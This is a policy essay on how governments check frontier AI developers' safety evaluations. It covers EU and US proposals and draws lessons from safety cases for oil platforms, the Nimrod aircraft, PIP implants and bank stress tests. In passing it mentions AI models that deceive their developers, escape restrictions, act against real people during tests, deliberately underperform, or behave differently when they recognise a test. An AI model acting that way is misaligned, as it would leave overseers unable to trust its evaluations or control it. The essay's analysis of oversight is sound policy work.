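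Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it. The developer has to give them access, which can include source code. The Commission can then require safeguards, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

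European law requires a technical judgement and gives a public authority the power to make it. The Code describes the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond ordinary best practice, so the standard can rise without an amendment. In early 2025 a developer might have met it with a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, but those puzzles alone would compare poorly with the cyber ranges evaluators use now.

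The AI Office can learn a good deal about the state of the art from tests run by others. For example, an official who has read AISI's findings on token budgets can reject a developer's test that is capped at 10 million tokens. But if every government relied on someone else to run such experiments, developers would soon decide what counts as the state of the art.

Using the evaluation power takes more staff than reading a report does. In 2025 the Commission put the AI Office's headcount at more than 125, but that included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists, and the office also promotes the use of AI. The same year the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in assessing severe risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Buying expertise is a reasonable start, but the best-qualified bidders may already be working inside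 the companies they would assess, as METR and Apollo Research are at OpenAI.

Developers must also report any "serious incident" to the AI Office, and the meaning of that term is also open to dispute. The Act defines it largely by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so an intrusion that someone stops in time may not count. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason. It wants a broader reading of the law and stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

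Near misses are useful to a regulator for the same reason failed tests are. If the AI Office hears about a model that escaped its developer's restrictions but did little damage, it has grounds to ask why the developer's evaluations didn't predict the escape. Without such reports, it has to rely largely on documents the developers wrote when deciding which models to evaluate.

### The White House accord

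On 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

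The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards. Until then, they will presumably have to use the companies' own rules or write their own criteria, much as New York's hiring auditors did. Even the January standards may not help much with capability tests, since a company with excellent internal controls can still run a bad test.

Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside evaluators and could perhaps name them as their auditors. Companies without outside evaluators had less than four weeks from the announcement to find an auditor. That is enough time to sign a contract with a large accounting firm, but not to train its staff to recognise when a model is deliberately underperforming.

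Breaking the accord carries no legal penalty, though a company that broke it would risk annoying an administration that buys its products and regulates its exports. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration as already approving advanced models before release in practice. If so, officials are judging test results without a statute that specifies what evidence they need or how a developer can appeal.

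### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, but they divide the job of judging those evaluations differently. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

**The FRONTIER Act** is the oldest of the three. Six House members, three from each party, sponsored the original version, which went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues report that the two are still talking, and describe the revision as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

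According to the July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the original would have required any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on it. Developers that also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have needed a framework and a yearly compliance audit. Only those that spent at least $10 billion, and had more than $5 billion in revenue, would have had to hire a licensed verifier to judge continuously whether their safeguards were good enough. A company that spent $3 billion a year on AI could therefore have built one of the world's strongest models without a verifier.

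A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could have suspended the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have had the burden of proof.

A Secretary would have found it hard, for example, to argue from Claude Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones that a disaster causing $1 billion in damage was present or impending. The power seems better suited to a model that has already escaped than to one that has only done well on a worrying test.

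Collecting better evidence takes time. METR's study of Anthropic's speed-up took 11 weeks, while a provisional order would have expired after about six and a half weeks. Officials could have worked faster with more staff, but only if those staff were already employed.

**The MONITOR Act** would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before they release an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced it on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Private verifiers would do the testing, as under FRONTIER, but a regulator who found their evidence inadequate could withhold approval and wait. That regulator would be in a much stronger position than one who had to win a hearing within weeks. But the Act gives the regulator little help in judging whether the evidence is adequate, so much depends on how closely officials examine the verifiers'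 work.

**The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which would give developers a reason to look for problems that the official tests miss.

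This is the closest any of the three comes to the permanent public test office that opponents of regulator-designed tests want to avoid. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself. Maloy says more mildly that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before wide release, and that outsiders should check it. Her description would also fit a law that relied on safety cases.

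The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could also limit how quickly a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. To enforce the limit on improvement, CAISI would have to measure how quickly capabilities grow. Estimates of Anthropic's speed-up varied widely with the method of analysis, so a developer accused of breaking the limit would have many grounds to dispute the measurement. The draft also allows limits on inputs such as computing power, which would be easier to enforce but less closely related to what the models can do.

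### What Anthropic has proposed

Anthropic has given Congress its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the leaked text. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the results.

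Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Anthropic defends the draft as a set of sensible policies that the company has promoted since June. Hashim's point about blocking has some merit, because a statute that lists the only grounds for an order can rule out others. The original FRONTIER Act would similarly have made its own emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

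*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the leaked draft. It outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would give reviewers time for roughly one assessment like METR's. Whether to block training is harder for reviewers to judge than whether to block a release, because the model may not exist yet and they would have to predict its abilities from earlier ones.

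### Words that leave the decision to somebody

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, observes that small differences in definitions have often held up AI legislation. Some of these differences also determine what a regulator gets to see. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act did not require actual harm for a "critical safety incident", unlike the state laws, but its definition left out models that deceive their developers. By July, the definition included deception if it happened outside a designed evaluation and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

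Because of the exception for evaluations, developers don't have to report every successful test of whether a model lies. But it isn't always clear what counts as part of an evaluation. During AISI's cyber evaluation in July, some models acted against real people on the open internet. If a model deceived its developer in similar circumstances, the developer would be the first to decide whether that happened inside the evaluation, and the regulator might never hear of it.

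FRONTIER's phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" leaves the most room for judgment. In the July version, it meant safeguards good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would have had to estimate both and compare them.

Suppose a verifier compares a model's harms and benefits in money. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so 1,000 deaths would count as a loss of about $13 billion. If the model's anticipated benefits were $20 billion, they would outweigh the loss even if the deaths were certain. No sensible verifier would approve that model, but the definition alone doesn't explain why. In the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, even a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of such an event was unacceptable, which is ten million times smaller than the risk the monetary comparison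 would allow.

Experience testing frontier models helps a verifier estimate the probability of a disaster. It doesn't help with choosing between these two standards, which is a decision about how much danger the public should accept. Under July's FRONTIER Act, a private firm hired by the developer would have made that decision, unless the regulator's rules for verifiers settled it first. Congress could make it instead, without AI specialists.

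"State of the art" is different, because specialists can largely settle what it means by looking at what the best testers do. They can only partly settle "reasonable" and "imminent". A tester can estimate how likely a model is to break into a hospital's network, but somebody else has to decide what likelihood is unacceptable.

### Who has the staff?

CAISI, which tested Kimi K3 with AISI, is the obvious American candidate to make the technical judgements, but Congress hasn't settled its role. In June, the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office proposed that CAISI evaluate AI systems and license private verifiers, with a budget of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. A month later, the FRONTIER Act gave the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and didn't mention CAISI.

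*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the July bill created the job of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would have had 180 days to write rules for frameworks, verifiers and model updates, and would then have had to license the verifiers and read all the reports. The bill authorised no budget for the office and gave it no special power to hire experts, whereas the June draft had allowed salaries above the normal government scale. The post also cites the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano from CAISI, and expresses doubt that either office would work well. It covers the bill as first introduced, which Trahan has since revised.

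The SAFE AI Act would need 36 government evaluators if teams as big as METR's at Anthropic joined each of the six companies in the White House accord. Assuming each evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including support staff and equipment, the total would be $18 million before computing for the tests. That is less than a fifth of what the June draft offered CAISI. Finding 36 qualified people who would rather work for the Commerce Department than for a developer would be harder than paying them.

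Relying on private verifiers requires fewer public employees but draws on the same small group of experts. The government also has to monitor the market for verifiers. The July FRONTIER Act would have required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry. The office's auditors could have traced payments, but would have needed an expert to judge the verifiers' technical work.

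Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined other organisations in September in asking the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards, and to require independent audits. The group's paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government gradually hand assurance over to private firms if a healthy market for it develops. Officials would approve the firms and keep the power to act when they fail. Starting with government assurance makes sense, because an office that starts by licensing firms may never gain the experience to recognise a poor test.

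The SAFE AI Act follows roughly this order, but slowly. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Models took less than half that time to go from first completing The Last Ones to solving AISI's much harder Zero Energy range. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency orders, so for most of those 18 months the Secretary could halt a model without evaluators inside the company to say whether it was dangerous.

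## What happened in industries where companies had to supply the proof?

For decades, oil companies, aircraft makers, implant manufacturers and banks have had to supply evidence of their own safety, which others were supposed to judge. Those judges ranged from government engineers who could stop an oil platform from operating to an adviser who approved a safety case without reading the reports behind it. Big official inquiries usually follow disasters, so the best-documented examples tend to be failures.

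### Oil platforms after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, investigated for two years and made 106 recommendations, as SPE's *Process Safety* recounts. Regulations in 1992 put some of the most important recommendations into law by requiring a safety case for every installation in British waters. Britain's nuclear industry had used safety cases since 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues.

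An operator had to show that it had adequate safety management systems and that it had cut, or would cut, the risk from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, decided whether to accept the case. After 30 November 1995, running an installation without an accepted case was illegal.

The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes how its inspectors handled the first 216 safety cases for existing installations. An inspector with a doubt usually raised it informally and then, if necessary, in writing. By the end of March 1995 the inspectors had sent 13 Level 1 notes, about problems the operator had to resolve before the regulator would accept the case, and 575 Level 2 notes, about problems that might prevent acceptance.

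In a limited sample of cases, about 45% of the notes were about engineering, 40% about the analysis of hazards and risks, and only 15% about management systems, the part that a general auditor would understand best. About one note in ten led to a tangible safety improvement, such as new equipment, and the biggest changes cost up to £8 million each. The other notes led the operator to clarify its argument or send more information.

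One in ten seems low for so much work. The regulator argued that operators fix problems before they submit a case because they know engineers will read it. That is plausible, and some managers agreed, but nobody could measure the effect, and a regulator has an obvious reason to believe in it.

The evaluation's best evidence on safety comes from 13 safety cases with enough figures to compare the risk before and after planned improvements. Before the work, the operators' calculations implied four deaths a year across the 13 installations. Afterwards they implied 1.19:

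(4 − 1.19) / 4 ≈ 70% less risk

Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. The other ten installations together accounted for a reduction of only about half a death a year, so the safety cases seem to have helped most where the danger was greatest.

But these were calculations in the operators' own documents, and they assumed that the operators would finish the work. Nobody had recorded an actual fall in deaths. The regulator also acknowledged that other laws, new technology and the shock of Piper Alpha had probably contributed. Researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies, and nine said that the rules had directly influenced how they managed safety. Most of the others credited Cullen's report. Britain hasn't had another offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but such disasters were rare before 1992 too. The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report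 left no stone unturned* reports that in 2018 the regulator warned that some operators had come "perilously close to disaster" through gas leaks.

The industry had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on compliance by the end of 1995, or roughly £6 million per installation. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers, 72% said the requirement made them more confident that someone was managing the risks, but more than a fifth wrongly thought that the regulator wrote the safety cases.

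Timing was also a problem. Companies planning a new platform had to submit a safety case at the design stage, but some of the first 13 arrived too late for the inspectors' comments to have much effect. Inspectors had little detail to assess if a case came early, and by the time a company could supply that detail, the design was already fixed. An AI developer that writes its safety case after training likewise does so when the design is already fixed.

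Regulators need a large permanent staff to read safety cases. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation employs more than 600 people and oversees about 35 licensed sites. Many of those employees don't assess safety cases, since the office also covers security and the transport of radioactive material, but METR's team of six inside Anthropic is still much smaller.

### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

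On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked or overflowed onto a pipe that could reach 400 degrees. Engineers had put the pipe there in about 1969, and two later modifications had made the danger worse.

The aircraft had a safety case that took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review and published it in 2009, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

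Three organisations had a chance to find the fatal fire hazard, according to the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work but left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fatal one, Hazard H73. At meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, sent a poorly briefed representative and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. A Ministry of Defence team then classified the fire hazard as "Tolerable".

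Only an engineer could have explained why H73 was intolerable, but anyone who read the reports carefully could have asked why so many hazards were still open. QinetiQ had plenty of engineers, so hiring a technically qualified reviewer doesn't guarantee a technical review.

Haddon-Cave thought the deeper problem was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because by the rule of thumb for events that haven't happened yet, 30 years without such a fire is consistent with a chance as high as about one in ten per year. The aircraft were also getting older and flying more. There had been warnings too, including fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and a hot-air duct that ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still under way.

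AI developers can fall into the same habit after a much shorter track record. If a company has released five models without a catastrophe, its staff may start to treat the safety case for the sixth as a formality.

The faults in the Nimrod's safety case were common in military safety cases. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes consultants who had never visited the type of aircraft they were writing about and who produced enormous documents partly to justify their invoices. The crews and engineers who worked with the Nimrod had no part in its safety case, and very few knew it existed. Audits tended to examine the process and ignore the substance.

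Lord Cullen, whose earlier inquiry had brought safety cases to the oil industry, had heard similar complaints when he investigated a fatal train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A former railway inspector told him that audits "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom considered whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. He recommended making them much shorter and renaming them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. He also wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write them, with a major role for front-line crews, instead of outsourcing them to industry.

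That last recommendation complicates the argument for making AI developers supply the proof. Haddon-Cave wanted to take that job away from the manufacturer and give it to the people who used and oversaw the aircraft. An oil company fits his principle because it runs its own platform. So does an AI developer that runs a model on its own computers, although it should probably involve the engineers who work with the model every day and know which restrictions the model tends to get around. But once a hospital or a robot maker builds the model into its own systems, the developer lacks much of the relevant knowledge.

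### The certifier and the breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants worldwide. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, its managers began filling some of them with cheap industrial silicone gel in about 2000. They mixed these with implants containing the proper medical gel, kept purchases of the industrial gel out of the company's books and falsified invoices. By the time the authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. Early studies found that PIP implants ruptured more often than others, and several health agencies advised women to have them removed.

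EU law required PIP to have a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved to check products. Most are private companies, and the manufacturer chooses one and pays it. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, to audit its quality system, examine the file describing the implant's design, and make sure afterwards that PIP kept to the approved system.

TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the business records or had anyone examine the implants, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records. Even a perfect design file and quality manual would not have shown what the factory was putting in the implants.

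Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier for €40,000, arguing that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The German courts asked the EU court what the law had required. The EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine products or inspect business records. But it did have to be alert, and if it had evidence that a product might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The law gave it the power to visit unannounced and order tests.

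A certifier must investigate when it has grounds for suspicion, but it is allowed to skip visits and tests that are some of the best ways to find those grounds. In this case, a French public agency received the first useful information in 2009.

The EU court left compensation largely to national law, and national judges disagreed about how easy the fraud was to spot. A German appeal court thought it so sophisticated that nobody could have expected TÜV Rheinland to uncover it. A French appeal court ruled in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed the gap between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the French court ordered the company to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women.

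The check the French court described takes only simple arithmetic. In an invented example, a factory that makes 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its supplier sold it only 10 tonnes, an accountant who knows nothing about silicone can see that something is wrong. PIP's forged invoices might have hidden such a gap, unless the accountant asked the supplier for its own figures.

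An auditor could use the same method on an AI developer. If the developer reports 300 attempts at a cyber test, each using 100 million tokens, its servers should have processed about 30 billion tokens. Records showing only 3 billion would suggest that most attempts stopped early or never took place.

TÜV Rheinland could also have had a laboratory test some implants. If half of all the implants contained industrial gel, a random sample of five would have had a 97% chance of including at least one that did (1 − 0.5⁵). If only a tenth did, a sample of five would have had a 41% chance and a sample of 30 a 96% chance. A laboratory can identify a gel, but the closest equivalent for AI is to repeat the capability test independently. A second low score could still mean that both teams had used a poor harness.

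France's highest court ruled in 2024 that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*. The EU had meanwhile replaced its rules on medical devices, but the European Commission now wants to relax the new ones. Under a December 2025 proposal, notified bodies would do fewer follow-up audits and make unannounced ones only "for-cause", according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). The Commission has a serious reason for this, since an evaluation found that the current rules had raised costs unnecessarily and delayed patients' access to devices (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). But companies have less to fear from unannounced audits if they know these will happen only after they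 arouse suspicion.

### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank needs capital, money from its shareholders and past profits, to absorb losses. How much it needs depends on how risky its loans are. Supervisors multiply each asset by a risk weight and add up the results:

capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

A bank's £100 million loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as £50 million when its capital requirement is calculated. If the bank can justify a weight of 25%, the loan counts as £25 million and needs half as much capital. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, drew up international rules that let large banks estimate many of these risks with their own models, subject to a supervisor's approval. The reasoning was that a bank knows its borrowers better than an official does, which is much like the case for letting AI developers choose their own tests.

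In 2013 the supervisors checked how consistent the models were. For the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk*, 15 international banks applied their models to the same hypothetical trading portfolios, and their risk estimates varied widely. Six months later the Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) found "considerable variation" in how more than 100 banks weighted their loans. Much of this variation was legitimate, because some banks lend to safer customers.

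To separate the two explanations, the committee looked at 32 banks' assessments of similar borrowers. Business Standard's *Model behaviour* explains that the committee assumed each bank had a capital ratio of 10%, then recalculated the ratio using average assessments instead of the bank's own. For the most extreme banks, the ratio moved by about two percentage points. For example, a bank with £10 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 10%. If average assessments raise its risk-weighted assets to £125 billion, the ratio drops to 8%, although the bank's loans haven't changed.

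Comparing banks in this way took much less work than building a better model for each one. The comparison couldn't show which bank was right or reveal a mistake they had all made, but supervisors could use it to decide where to start asking questions.

An AI regulator could copy the exercise by giving every developer's testing team the same downloadable model, such as Kimi K3, and asking how far the model gets through The Last Ones. If one team never got it past step 10, even though the American and British institutes had seen it finish, the regulator would have reason to doubt the low scores that team reported for its own company's models. Average progress would be a better measure than the number of completions, because completions are so rare that a team could see none by chance. A team might try harder in the exercise than in a real test before a release, so the results would be better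 evidence of its ability than of its honesty.

### Why the Federal Reserve wrote its own test

After the financial crisis of 2008, few people trusted banks' own estimates of what they could survive. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, tested the 19 largest banks in early 2009 and found that ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total. Congress made the tests a yearly requirement in 2010.

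The Fed invents a severe recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and so on. Banks send in detailed data about their loans and other assets. The Fed then uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses and how far its capital ratio would fall.

The test result affects how much capital the bank must have. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists a minimum ratio of 4.5% for every large bank, plus a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5% that depends partly on the test. The most important international banks also have a surcharge of at least 1%. If a bank's ratio fell by four points in the imaginary recession, its buffer would be roughly 4%, and it would need about 8.5% before any surcharge.

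This is a regulator-designed test. The Fed can keep it up to date partly because mortgages are much alike from bank to bank, and because there are records of how borrowers behaved in earlier recessions. Writing a new scenario each year also costs far less than building a new cyber range.

Even so, a scenario can miss the next danger. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds. The Fed's severe scenarios around that time assumed interest rates would fall. The bank was not yet subject to the test, but it might well have passed if it had taken it.

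In the 2026 test, 32 banks lost about $708 billion in the hypothetical recession, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points and stayed above the minimum. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, took this as evidence of a strong banking system (Federal Reserve, 2026). It is some evidence, but how much depends on how demanding the scenario was, because the banks would also have done well in an easier recession.

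The stress test results also have no immediate effect on the banks' requirements. In February 2026 the Fed voted to keep every bank's stress buffer unchanged until 2027 while it revises its models in response to public comments. In 2025 it had proposed making the test more transparent and averaging results over more than one year so that the requirements would vary less (Federal Reserve 2026).

Disclosing more about the models lets outside economists find mistakes in them. It also lets a bank buy more of the assets whose risks the models underestimate, much as an AI developer could train for a test it had seen. But a company that fails a secret test can't easily tell whether the test was wrong. A regulator that wrote capability tests for AI would also have to choose how much to disclose.

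### Powers that nobody had to use

The offshore inspectors could refuse a safety case, and they asked hundreds of awkward questions before accepting one. TÜV Rheinland could have arrived unannounced, tested the implants and withdrawn PIP's certificate. QinetiQ could have read BAE Systems' reports and refused to sign. Both companies had enough authority and access, but neither had a firm obligation to look at the evidence, enforced by somebody who would notice if it didn't.

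An AI law could create that obligation with little added burden by requiring an auditor to rerun at least one important test for each major model, choose the test without telling the developer in advance, and publish how many reruns it had done. The auditor could still do this badly, but it could not comply by simply accepting the developer's file.

TÜV Rheinland relied on PIP for its fee, which made matters worse. But payment can't explain everything, since the Ministry of Defence was paying for the Nimrod work and had every reason to want a safe aircraft. The ministry's staff were distracted by budget cuts and reorganisation, and they thought they already knew the aircraft was safe.

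### How different is AI?

Regulators in these industries could compare at least some of a company's claims with past events. Oil companies estimated the risk of deaths using data on past leaks and fires, though some managers still doubted the figures. Banks had records of defaults. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes.

Governments and industry often pay attention to weak regulation only after a major accident, as Barrell observed in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) while running Britain's offshore safety division. Cullen could work out what had gone wrong by examining a platform that had already been destroyed. Legislators are sensibly trying to write rules for AI before a disaster happens, but this means they have to guess which failures matter most.

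The physics of fires and explosions is also stable, so an engineer who studied gas explosions in 1990 can still use that knowledge to assess a platform. Knowledge of how to test AI goes out of date much faster. A platform's managers might also tidy up before an inspection, but that doesn't make the steel stronger, whereas a model may behave differently because it recognises a test.

Finance is closer to AI in this respect. Banks respond to the rules, and new kinds of loan can make old data misleading. That is probably one reason the regulator there wrote its own test and changes the scenario every year.

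Speed is the greatest difficulty for safety cases. Oil companies had two and a half years after the rules took effect to get a case accepted for every installation. Most platforms changed so slowly that by March 1995 the regulator had received 216 original cases but only four major revisions. A frontier AI developer might need four major revisions in a year, and a review that took as long as the Nimrod safety case would end several generations of models too late.

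In other ways AI is easier to check. There are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator could examine all of them, whereas offshore inspectors after Piper Alpha had to deal with more than 200 installations. Software is also easy to copy, so a reviewer with secure access to a model can have it attack a simulated network 300 times in parallel and keep a full record of every attempt. Offshore inspectors could not repeatedly set fire to a platform to measure how often the crew survived. A regulator that relied only on the developer's written argument would give up one of its few advantages over those inspectors.
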